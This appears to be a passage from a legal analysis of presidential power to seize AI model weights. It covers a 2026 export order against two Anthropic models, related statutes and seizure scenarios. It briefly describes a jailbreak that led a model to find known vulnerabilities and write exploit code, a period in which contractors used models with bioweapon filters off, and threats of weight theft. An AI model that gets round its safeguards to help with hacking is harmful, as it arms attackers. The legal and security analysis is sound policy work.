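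Thomas, the justice most willing to let Congress hand over control of foreign trade, has a theory under which a president needs a law to take a company's property, though he has also said, in *Zivotofsky*, that presidents have power to repel sudden attacks. A developer's servers are plainly property. Weights are a less traditional kind, and Thomas thinks Congress may delegate its power to grant patents and copyrights.

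## The June 2026 export order against two Anthropic models

Four months after the tariff ruling, the Trump administration restricted who could use two of Anthropic's models, partly because it feared that Chinese military intelligence might use them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a 2018 export statute and claimed no inherent power. The order left the models in Anthropic's possession.

### Eighteen days

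Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive security work. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release.

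Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a "jailbreak," a way around a model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report.

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. News Times (2026), reprinting a Bloomberg article, quotes its demand that Anthropic apply for an "individually-validated license" before any export of the models. The requirement covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including those employed by Anthropic in the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

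That weekend, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick what legal authority and evidence he had.

Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On June 26 he let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 and credited the company with "significant progress," according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he wrote that a license was "no longer required" for either model, as Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. Fable 5 was available again the next day.

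### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

Rozenshtein summarizes the government's account, as given by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, and Anthropic refused the administration's request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and described the export order as a reluctant last resort.

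Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes a much more ordinary technique, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that people already knew about. Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could write the exploit code.

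If those tests are right, blocking this technique kept nothing from China that it didn't already have. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, although it says testers at the Commerce Department agreed its safeguards were "extraordinarily strong." Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but refuses more harmless requests. The government therefore got roughly the fix that Sacks said it had wanted from the start.

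Lutnick's public explanation for lifting the order was vaguer. He wrote on X that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

Anthropic and the administration were in conflict before the export order. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the administration had put the company on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking abilities. These facts don't prove that the danger was a pretext, but outsiders had little way to tell because Lutnick's letter gave no technical details. A court reviewing an emergency seizure of weights could face the same difficulty, with more at stake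 for the developer.

### How the letter worked

In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress let the executive branch control exports of civilian goods, software and technology that could harm national security. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the rules, called the Export Administration Regulations. BIS normally assigns items to categories on a published list, which companies check to see whether their products need a license.

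BIS can move faster by privately notifying one company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a license for a particular export. The requirement applies immediately, without a published draft or public comments. BIS had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Lutnick gave two legal grounds. One was a military-intelligence regulation that lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for this fear. But it says that using this ground to impose a worldwide requirement covering every foreign person is unprecedented.

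A programmer in Toronto plainly does not work for Chinese military intelligence. The government's best argument for a broad order is that one limited to China would have been easy to evade, since Chinese companies already reached American models through proxies that hid their location. That argument is sensible, but the regulation's list of countries suggests that its drafters intended a narrower scope.

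The other ground was a provision of the 2018 act that allows "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the provision before (Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). The four House members pointed out that the act also requires consultation between agencies and public notice when the department identifies such a technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether Lutnick had followed that process and, if not, what allowed him to skip it.

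Commerce could argue that an interim control is meant to take effect before a slow process ends. If a court disagreed, the order would have the same defect as the agreement on Canadian potatoes, which the appeals court called void because officials had ignored the procedure Congress set.

### Why weights fit the rules better than answers do

An export license requirement applies only if something is exported. The deemed-export rule treats a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export, so the dispute over the June order is largely about what counts as a release.

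If a Chinese citizen working at Anthropic's San Francisco office receives a copy of Fable 5's weights, that employee has the model and could run it on other machines. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that this transfer is probably a release.

Suppose a customer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to find a bug. The customer receives an answer but never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. BIS had traditionally treated this kind of access as a service. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website when Lutnick sent his letter.

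Commerce could reply that distillation, training a rival model on another model's answers, blurs the line between those answers and the model itself. Moonshot's use of Fable 5 shows that the worry is real. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing distillation to reverse-engineering ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, the version a computer runs, but the deemed-export rule still excludes object code. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why distillation should make sharing an answer one. That seems right as a reading of the rules, even if it leaves a serious gap in the controls.

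Rozenshtein also suggests that some of the models' answers may themselves be controlled technology. The rules define technology to include information needed to develop or use other controlled items, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. This theory could justify restricting dangerous answers, but it would justify cutting off all foreign users only if Anthropic's filters couldn't separate those answers from the rest, a point the two sides disputed. Lutnick's letter also named the two models and didn't mention their answers.

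Export rules don't fit weights perfectly either. Information counts as technology only if it is needed to develop, produce or use some item, and Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick never identified the item. The regulations do list "models" as a form of technology, but that wording dates to at least 1996 and wasn't written with AI in mind. Still, a file of weights can leave the country or pass to a foreign employee in a way that export law recognizes. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that a control also has to come before a developer publishes the weights, because the developer can't control them afterward.

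### The control on weights that nobody enforced

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, Commerce published the AI Diffusion Rule, which added model weights to its export control list. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security did not formally rescind the AI Diffusion Rule until November 19, 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which states that the rule "has never been enforced." So in June 2026 a control on weights was technically still in the regulations, but the department had disowned it, and Lutnick relied on other provisions.

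The November rule's new controls concern chips. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to foreign data centers that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. Commerce does not appear to have put any new control on weights between then and early December 2026. The chip rule could still make stolen weights harder to run.

This history is a problem for a president who later claims inherent power on the ground that the export rules don't cover weights. Congress had given the executive branch a way to list sensitive technologies, one administration used it for weights, and the next removed the listing. The executive branch reopened that gap itself and could probably close it again with another rule.

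### A lawsuit without a ruling

Anthropic objected to the June order but complied. One of its customers, an American company called Legion LegalTech, had built its platform on Fable 5 and employed developers in Canada. Legion sued in federal court in Washington on June 23 and asked a judge to throw out the order, as The Next Web (2026) reports.

Legion argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports Legion's view that no existing export classification covered access to a cloud-hosted model.

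The company dropped the case once access returned, so no judge decided whether Commerce had the power it used. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, as saying the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process." That question is still open, and Commerce could send another such letter at any time.

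A short order can easily end before a court rules on it. Judge Pine needed three weeks to rule against Truman in 1952, which was quick, and the order against Anthropic lasted only eighteen days. A ten-day seizure of weights might also end before any court ruled on the president's power. The developer could still sue for compensation afterward, but the government would already have had what it wanted.

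### The bill the Senate hasn't passed

In January 2026, the House voted to give Commerce much of the power over remote use that Lutnick, in his letter five months later, assumed it already had. The bill passed 369–22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*.

The *Remote Access Security Act*, as passed by the U.S. House, would let the Commerce Department regulate a foreign person's remote use of a controlled item over the internet or another network. The commerce secretary would first have to find that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The department would also have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned rules, but it wouldn't need their approval.

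Supporters of the Remote Access Security Act were thinking mainly of Chinese companies that rent American chips in the cloud. Its sponsor, Representative Mike Lawler, said in *Lawler’s Remote Access Security Act Passes House* (Office of Rep. Lawler, 2026) that "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items." The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee. On June 25, while the order against Anthropic was still fully in force, supporters were urging Congress to pass the bill (FDD Action, *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). It does not appear to have advanced since.

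A developer challenging another order like June's would quote Lawler to argue that the House wouldn't have needed a bill if existing law already covered remote use. The argument is decent but not conclusive, because Congress sometimes passes laws to settle a doubt, and the Senate's inaction isn't evidence either way. In 1947, Congress considered a general seizure power and rejected it, whereas here the House wanted the executive to have more power and the Senate hasn't voted.

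The bill's content matters more to the question of seizure than its fate. The House was worried enough about China to pass it by such a wide margin, yet it chose a power to "regulate" remote access and did not provide for the government to take custody of a company's model.

### The unpublished framework

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary cooperation between the government and frontier AI developers. The order stated that nothing in the relevant section authorized "mandatory governmental licensing" of new models. The administration reportedly finalized the resulting framework in early August but kept it secret. It was still unpublished on October 13, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

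OpenAI cooperated in this way on June 26, when at the government's request it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The administration cleared a wide release in July. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal policy group, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that a developer that had just watched the government shut down Anthropic's models could hardly feel free to refuse such a request.

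Conner also says that Trump took control of model releases without explicit authority from Congress. That is a fair description of the framework, but less so of the June order, which at least cited a statute. The framework would do little to help a president defend a seizure of weights in court, because developers' consent, even reluctant consent, doesn't establish a power to take their weights when they refuse.

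### What a letter can and can't stop

The June order is good evidence that a president often won't need to seize anything. One letter on a Friday evening made two frontier models unavailable worldwide. Anthropic complied under threat of prosecution, although it disagreed with the order and lawyers doubted its legal basis.

A similar letter would have a stronger legal basis against a developer planning to sell its weights to a Chinese company, because the weights would actually leave the country. The president wouldn't need to send officers to the data center unless the developer seemed likely to defy the order.

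Insiders are a harder problem. A letter could bar foreign employees from the weights, but it would not stop an American employee from selling them. Rozenshtein warned that a control on the weights might also lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Lutnick did have to exempt Anthropic's foreign staff from the Mythos 5 restriction two weeks later, and a two-week delay would be far too long during an intrusion.

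An export letter is nearly useless against hackers. It restricts what a company may send or release, but it doesn't put anyone in charge of disconnecting the servers. This is the gap a president would be most tempted to fill by claiming inherent power.

But the developer would usually want the hackers out as much as the government did. Even in June, while the two sides were arguing in public, Anthropic's technical staff met with officials almost daily for the first few days, according to the Miami Herald. A president would need to take the servers by force only if the developer refused to act or couldn't, and would have to convince a court of that. Even then, the *Flying Fish* case shows that a gap in a trade law doesn't give the president power to fill it.

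Lutnick cited a statute rather than the president's foreign-affairs power, even though he was acting in a hurry, against a company the administration disliked, and under rules that fit badly. He may simply have used the authority his department had. But his choice is consistent with the government's position in the tariff case, where its lawyers also preferred a doubtful statute to a claim of inherent power.

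The June order would be weak support for a later seizure, though lawyers defending one might cite it as the start of a practice of presidential control over frontier models. The order lasted less than three weeks, members of both parties questioned it within six days, and Anthropic had its weights the whole time.

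## Statutes that already restrict the transfer of technology

Secretary Lutnick based the June order on an export statute, and Congress has passed many other laws about technology, secrets and foreign-owned property. Under Jackson's test, these laws could determine whether a president who seized model weights would be acting where Congress has been silent or, like Truman, against its will.

### Seizing technology before an unlawful export

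Congress has authorized officers to seize technology in one situation, to stop an illegal export. In June 1917, two months after the United States entered the First World War, Congress let the government seize weapons "or other articles" that someone was about to export illegally. It amended that law, the U.S. Code's *Illegal exportation of war materials*, in 1997 to cover modern export controls. The secretary of commerce "may seize and detain" any "technology which is intended to be or is being exported" in violation of export laws, and the president may use "land or naval forces" to carry out the law.

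This power applies to American owners as well as foreign ones. It requires neither a declared emergency nor a foreign interest in the property, and owners aren't paid for forfeited goods. Counsel Stack's *Illegal exportation of war materials* lists related cases about semiconductor-making equipment and jammers for roadside bombs. The 2018 export-control act also lets Commerce detain and seize controlled items. Export laws haven't always included such a power. *Waisbord v. United States* (1950) describes an argument that the export law of 1940 provided only for fines and prison, so any power to forfeit goods had to come from the 1917 act.

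A president could use the 1917 act against a developer that tried to send its weights to a Chinese company, provided the transfer broke an export law. Weights aren't on the Commerce Department's control list, so the department would first have to impose a license requirement, perhaps by letter, as it did in June. If the developer defied that requirement, officers could seize the weights under authority Congress has already granted, and the president wouldn't need to rely on inherent power.

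The act applies less clearly to theft. Hackers who copy weights break laws against theft, but the act's sentence about technology requires a violation of "laws governing such exports." The older sentence, about weapons and other articles, requires only a violation "of law." The president's lawyers could answer that a Chinese intelligence service sending controlled technology home has plainly exported it without a license. That argument is reasonable if the weights are subject to export controls, but it's still unclear what officers could seize, because the hackers are exporting their own copy while the original stays on the developer's server. Congress also let officers seize a "vessel, vehicle, or aircraft" containing the goods, but didn't mention computers.

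The lawyers might add that the hackers intend to export every copy they can reach, and that the statute doesn't specify whose intention counts. But forfeiture would be a strange penalty for the victim of a theft. A court could perhaps avoid forfeiture by allowing only temporary detention, because the list of property subject to forfeiture includes "other articles" but doesn't mention technology.

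### Foreign property and emergency powers

A president who declares an emergency under IEEPA gets many more tools, but they apply mostly to property with a foreign connection. A Justice Department opinion quotes the statutory language, which covers "any property in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest."

Courts have read "any interest" broadly. In 2002 a federal appeals court refused to lift a Treasury freeze on the assets of the Global Relief Foundation, an Illinois charity, partly because the charity held its money for the benefit of people abroad. A president's lawyers could try a similar argument against a developer with foreign investors, but it would be weaker, because shareholders don't normally own a company's property and a developer doesn't hold its weights for their benefit the way a charity holds donations for its recipients.

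If the lawyers did find a foreign interest, the government might not need to take ownership. The statute, as published by OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, also lets a president "block during the pendency of an investigation." Blocking leaves the property in the owner's name but stops the owner from using or moving it without permission, which is close to what a president worried about theft would want.

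IEEPA's narrower power to confiscate property covers only the property of foreign parties that "planned, authorized, aided, or engaged in" hostilities or an attack against the United States. The government may then use or sell that property "for the benefit of the United States," according to the text on OpenJurist. A president who called a Chinese intrusion an attack could perhaps confiscate servers that the hackers owned in the United States, but not servers that belonged to the developer.

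IEEPA also has an exception that bars a president from stopping "information or informational materials" from crossing the border, "regardless of format or medium of transmission." Two federal judges relied on this exception in 2020 when they blocked President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. The Harvard Law Review essay describes Fable 5 and its answers as "arguably informational materials," and Legion LegalTech made the same argument in its lawsuit over the June order.

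Model weights differ from the films, posters and artworks that Congress listed in IEEPA's exception for informational materials, because people run weights on a computer and don't read them. The exception also leaves out some exports that the government controls under other laws. It limits only the authority that IEEPA grants, so a president claiming inherent power could argue that it doesn't apply. Still, the exception suggests that Congress was wary of letting presidents use emergency powers to restrict the flow of information.

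### Atomic secrets and secret patents

Congress has given the government power to take nuclear material from private holders. In 1946 it made the government the owner of all fissionable material in the country, and it didn't allow private ownership until 1964. Companies now hold plutonium and enriched uranium under license. If Congress declares a war or national emergency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may "order the recapture of any special nuclear material" and enter a plant to get it. The government must pay "just compensation" for any damage this causes. The commission can also take material back from a company whose license it revokes.

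The Atomic Energy Act covers information too. Its "Restricted Data" category includes all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, even data produced by a private researcher, unless the government has declassified it. The attorney general can ask a court to stop someone from disclosing it.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, propose the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying AI research. They think Congress would have to pass a new law to let agencies classify it, but say existing emergency powers might be enough in a true emergency. Their proposal concerns research more than weights, but it also starts from the fact that Congress has passed no equivalent act for AI.

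The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers any technology. If a defense agency decides that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the patent office must order that the invention "be kept secret." Each order lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it. The inventor still owns the invention and can claim compensation for damage caused by the order. But the law depends on someone applying for a patent, and a developer that keeps its weights as a trade secret has no reason to apply for one.

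### Seizing a stolen secret from the thief

Trade-secret law is more relevant to hacking. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes stealing a trade secret for the benefit of a foreign government a crime punishable by up to 15 years in prison. The attorney general can also ask a court for an injunction against a violation.

A law Congress passed in 2016 lets the owner of a stolen trade secret ask a federal judge, without warning the other side, to have officers seize property "necessary to prevent the propagation or dissemination of the trade secret." The judge may grant the request "only in extraordinary circumstances" and must hold a hearing within seven days. The court keeps what the officers take, and a person harmed by a wrongful seizure can sue the owner who asked for it.

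Congress has therefore considered how to stop a stolen secret from spreading, and it chose a seizure that the owner requests, a judge approves and officers carry out against the person holding the stolen copy. A president who took weights from their owner without asking a judge would follow almost none of that procedure.

The president's lawyers would be right that the procedure can't do much about a hacker in Shanghai. They would also cite a section stating that the trade-secret law does not "preempt or displace any other remedies." But that section protects remedies that other laws provide, and no such law authorizes a seizure based on inherent power.

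### The requisition power that expired

Title II of the Defense Production Act of 1950 once gave the president something like the power he would want for seizing model weights. It let him requisition equipment and materials for national defense if the need was immediate, other ways of getting them had failed and the government paid. Title II was one of the laws that Truman chose not to use against the steel companies. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress let it expire in 1953, along with the titles on wages, prices and labor disputes.

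Title I of the Defense Production Act, which is still in force, can compel a company to do business with the government. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic unless it accepted the Pentagon's terms for military use of its models. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) divides Title I into a well-established power to make companies fill government orders first and two broader powers that courts have barely tested. One lets the president "require acceptance and performance" of contracts. The other lets the president direct the distribution of materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as the president thinks national defense requires.

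The allocation power is worded broadly, and a president might argue that it covers ordering a developer to keep weights on a disconnected machine, or even to hand them over. But the government has used it to get scarce goods to the people who needed them, rationing metals such as aluminum and copper in the Korean War and directing medical supplies during the pandemic. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) notes that the president must find a material to be "scarce and critical." Weights are valuable but easy to copy, and the president would be trying to stop their distribution.

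The Defense Production Act's power to compel contracts is similarly limited, because a company may refuse a government order for "an item not supplied" unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Anthropic sells access to its models but not the weights, so it could refuse an order for them on that ground. President Biden used the act to make developers report on their weights, but he relied on its power to gather information, and President Trump later revoked his order.

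The Defense Production Act was still in force in early December 2026, but most of it will expire on December 11 unless Congress extends it again. In December 2025, Congress had set the expiration date at September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026) contains a section moving that date to December 11. The section was part of a larger spending bill, and the Senate's version reached the House on September 1, according to the Congressional Record (2026). The House passed it 370–48 that day, and it became law on September 2, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. In October the administration was using the act to fund a gas pipeline and power lines, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed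 energy projects* (2026).

An extension would not restore the requisition power. A separate law, the 1948 draft act, still lets the president take "immediate possession" of a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory order for military supplies. In 1952, Jackson counted that power among the procedures Congress had already provided. It is a way to obtain goods for the armed forces, and it would not apply to a developer that had not refused such an order.

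### The case that Congress withheld seizure

A developer fighting a seizure would argue that these laws form a pattern:

| Law | Whose property can the government take or hold? | On what conditions? |
|---|---|---|
| 1917 act on illegal exports | Anyone's, including an American owner's | An unlawful export is planned or under way |
| IEEPA | It can freeze property with a foreign interest, and confiscate only a foreign attacker's | A declared emergency, plus hostilities or an attack for confiscation |
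| Atomic Energy Act | A licensee's nuclear material | Congress declares a war or emergency, or the commission revokes the license |
| Invention Secrecy Act | Nobody's, though it can order an invention kept secret | Someone applies for a patent |
| Trade-secret law | That of someone holding a stolen secret | The secret's owner asks and a judge agrees |
| Defense Production Act | No express power to requisition since 1953 | It can compel contracts and allocate materials for national defense |

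None of these laws clearly authorizes the government to take technology from an American owner who has broken no law, has no foreign partner and holds no government license. In *Little v. Barreme*, Chief Justice John Marshall inferred a limit on presidential power from a law about ships sailing to France, and Justices Frankfurter and Jackson drew similar inferences in the steel case. The expiration of Title II strengthens the inference that Congress has withheld the power to take technology from such an owner, because Title II contained a general requisition power and Congress let it expire.

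Justice Thurgood Marshall made a more recent version of the argument in *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971). The Nixon administration asked the courts to stop two newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War, and lost 6–3. Most of the majority wrote about freedom of the press, but Marshall's concurrence was about which branch makes the law. Congress had twice refused to give the executive this kind of power. It rejected a proposal in 1917 to let the president forbid the publication of defense information in wartime, and another in 1957 to make disclosing classified information a crime. Citing the steel case, Marshall wrote that courts should not use their contempt power against conduct that Congress had "specifically declined to prohibit."

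Congress rejected the 1917 proposal while writing the same act that lets officers seize illegal exports. Because Congress gave the president one power over dangerous transfers and refused another, it is harder to treat a gap in that act as an oversight.

Marshall's opinion has limits as a precedent for a case about seizing model weights. He wrote only for himself, and he was explaining why judges shouldn't help the executive, whereas a president seizing weights would act before any court challenge. He also accepted that the president's foreign-affairs and military powers might sometimes justify asking a court to protect national security. Most importantly, he could point to two refusals by Congress, while Congress has held no comparable vote on taking custody of model weights.

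### The case that Congress is silent

The president's lawyers would start from the fact that Congress has never voted on seizing model weights. In 1947 the House considered and rejected a general seizure power, which is why Frankfurter could treat that year's labor law as a decision against seizure. Congress passed the laws in the table over the course of a century to deal with arms smuggling, sanctions, atomic bombs, patents, trade secrets and military supplies, and did not design them as a single system.

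On this view, none of these laws addresses an American company that is about to lose its model to a foreign spy. The export laws mainly concern people who send technology abroad, and the trade-secret law mainly concerns people who have stolen it. Rehnquist wrote in *Dames & Moore* that Congress can't anticipate everything a president may need to do. The Atomic Energy Act also helps the president's case a little. Congress passed it a year after Hiroshima, so the lack of a law for AI may just mean that Congress is late.

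Massey (2025), in *AI Foundation Models and National Security*, partly supports this reading. Massey, a Marine Corps lawyer, found that federal law strongly controls AI deals with foreign parties but leaves a gap where there is no such deal, including when American developers publish their models openly. A theft involves no deal either. But Massey wanted Congress to fill the gap with legislation, and did not suggest that a president could fill it alone.

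Congress never foresaw weights, but it did set up a procedure for adding new technologies to export controls. In 1997 it gave Commerce a power over "technology" in general, and in 2018 it told the executive branch to keep identifying emerging technologies that might need controls. Commerce briefly used that system for weights in 2025. A president therefore can't easily rely on Congress's failure to anticipate weights.

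The expiration of Title II is weaker evidence of congressional opposition than the 1947 vote, so it hurts the president's case less than the developer would claim. Congress let the requisition power lapse together with wage and price controls, just as the Korean War was ending, and may have been clearing away wartime measures in general with little thought to requisition. The lapse still leaves the president without a power that Congress knew how to grant.

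Which of Jackson's categories a weights seizure falls into depends largely on how a judge defines the subject. Congress has legislated thoroughly on illegal technology exports, including when officers may seize the goods, but much less on protecting a developer from foreign spies during an intrusion. In 1952 Jackson defined the subject broadly, as the seizure of private property, and found that Congress had already covered it. A judge who followed him would probably put a weights seizure in the third category, at least where an existing law offered a workable alternative. The second category becomes plausible only where the president can show that no existing law would have worked in time.

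### Bills that would let the government block a model

Members of Congress have introduced bills that would address AI models directly. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would bar developers from deploying advanced AI systems without taking part in an Energy Department testing program, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. The department could ask for a system's code, training data and model weights, and would have to give Congress options for overseeing a future superintelligent system, including nationalization.

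The bill would therefore let the government keep a model off the market and obtain a copy of its weights, which no existing law clearly allows. It would not let the president take the developer's own copies. Its sponsors treated nationalization as an option for Congress to consider later, which suggests they didn't think a president could already order it.

The pending bill to renew the Defense Production Act would extend it to 2031, but would let the president use the Title I priority powers only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A president who feared Chinese spies could easily declare a national emergency, so the new limit might not matter much in practice. But the Congressional Research Service reports that a House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April 2026, which suggests that members of both parties want to put conditions on the president's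 power to compel companies.

Both bills will die if Congress doesn't pass them before its current term ends on January 3, 2027. That alone would imply very little, since most bills die without a vote, and members might oppose the Hawley–Blumenthal bill because they dislike AI regulation, want a different agency in charge or prefer a stronger law. Courts usually give such inaction little weight. In *Dames & Moore*, Rehnquist counted failed bills in the president's favor, but those bills would have restricted a practice that presidents had followed for more than a century. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would grant a new power, so its failure could not help a president who claimed to have that power already.

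A recorded vote against letting the government hold weights would give a developer the kind of evidence that Justice Frankfurter had in 1952 and Justice Thurgood Marshall had in 1971. Passing a bill that let the government hold weights could also hurt a president who wanted to act alone. If a law set out when the government may obtain weights, the president would find it much harder to argue that Congress was silent about taking them in any other way.

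## Three scenarios of an intrusion, a transfer and a takeover

A president might want to seize a developer's model weights because spies are copying them, because the developer is about to send them somewhere unsafe, or because its security looks too weak to protect them for long. The precedents and statutes support these three seizures to very different degrees. The scenarios below are hypothetical, and in each one the developer objects, because a court would have no dispute to decide if the company handed over its servers willingly.

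### How real is the danger?

Until recently China had only limited reasons to steal an American model. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a congressional commission in April that this was changing. The best models now find software flaws that hackers can use, and their developers hold long lists of newly discovered flaws. Anthropic had also kept its Mythos model from the general public, so China could learn the model's capabilities only by stealing it. But Lohn thought China's incentives were mixed, because Beijing worries about relying on foreign technology that might contain hidden triggers, and Chinese models have tended to be only about half a year behind.

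Three security failures that came to light in 2026 involved no known theft of weights. According to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026), security testers got into an OpenAI employee's account and from there reached the company's private code. OpenAI fixed the flaws and paid the testers $6,500. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors used Anthropic models outside their assigned work, through a gap that stayed open for several weeks. In October, prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder in a conference room. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that OpenAI had no sign that the engineer took weights, and that the complaint doesn't explain what the recordings were for.

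The companies take the threat from insiders seriously. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited intelligence staff to watch for risks among its own employees. Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had tried to get jobs there and that it expected more to try.

Outsiders can't easily judge how well all this works. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced a security standard meant to prevent the theft of model weights. Under Anthropic's policy at the time, the standard covered criminals, ordinary insiders and broad state hacking campaigns, but not employees recruited by a state or novel attacks by a state. RAND had concluded in 2024 that no developer could yet hold off a top-priority operation by the most capable states, and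 that building defenses able to do so would take years and probably government help.

A president could use this evidence to show that a serious theft might happen, but the government would need intelligence that the public, and perhaps the developer, could not see in order to show that one is under way.

### Deference on facts and deference on power

Courts rarely question a finding that a foreign country or group is dangerous. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), five justices upheld restrictions on travelers from a group of mostly Muslim countries and declined to examine closely how persuasive the president's security reasons were. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Court accepted the government's judgment that teaching a terrorist group peaceful methods could help it commit violence, without requiring detailed proof.

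In both cases Congress had already given the government the power it used. Immigration law lets a president suspend the entry of foreigners if he finds it would harm the country, and an antiterrorism law made the teaching a crime. Chief Justice Roberts, who wrote both opinions, added in 2010 that the Court does not defer to the government's reading of the First Amendment, even when national security is at stake.

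In the steel case, the companies filed nothing to contradict the government's sworn statements about ammunition and atomic plants, and Truman still lost. A developer could likewise accept everything the president says about Chinese spies and argue only that no law lets him take its servers.

*Sterling v. Constantin* (1932) gives judges a way to decide whether the facts justify the use of an emergency power. In 1931 Governor Ross Sterling of Texas declared martial law in the East Texas oil fields and used troops to limit production. Chief Justice Hughes allowed a governor a wide range of honest judgment in an emergency, provided that the measures were "directly related" to ending the disorder, but he left it to judges to decide whether the governor had gone too far. Sterling lost because there had been no uprising for the troops to put down. The case concerned the rights of oil producers against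 a state, so it doesn't define a president's power, but a court could easily borrow its test of whether the means fit the end.

How much a judge defers would probably depend on what the president has found. Intelligence agencies know far more than any court about whether Chinese officers are inside a network. But a finding that an American company's access controls are too weak is more like a finding that a factory is unsafe, which judges routinely review.

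### Spies are copying the weights

Suppose American intelligence sees Chinese operatives copying a new model's weights out of a developer's network. The developer wants to keep the servers running because its engineers think they can block the intruders and because disconnecting the servers would cut off its customers. The president, citing no statute, orders federal officers to disconnect the servers, control access to them for 72 hours while removing the intruders, and then return the servers to the developer.

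*Mitchell v. Harmony* is the closest precedent, and these facts would meet its requirement of immediate danger if the government could prove them. The order is as short and definite as the one Justice Frankfurter declined to rule on in the steel case, although it lacks the congressional approval he mentioned. Justice Burton's exception for a threatened attack also helps the government. If no existing procedure would have worked in time, a court could place the order in Justice Jackson's second category, where Congress is silent.

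The developer's best reply is that officers could have asked a judge for a warrant. In April 2021 the FBI used one to get into hundreds of privately owned American mail servers, without asking the owners beforehand, and delete software that hackers had left there. Microsoft had blamed the first of those attacks on a group backed by the Chinese state. A federal judge can approve a warrant by telephone, and a warrant can cover property that someone has used to commit a crime, which might well include a server that hackers control.

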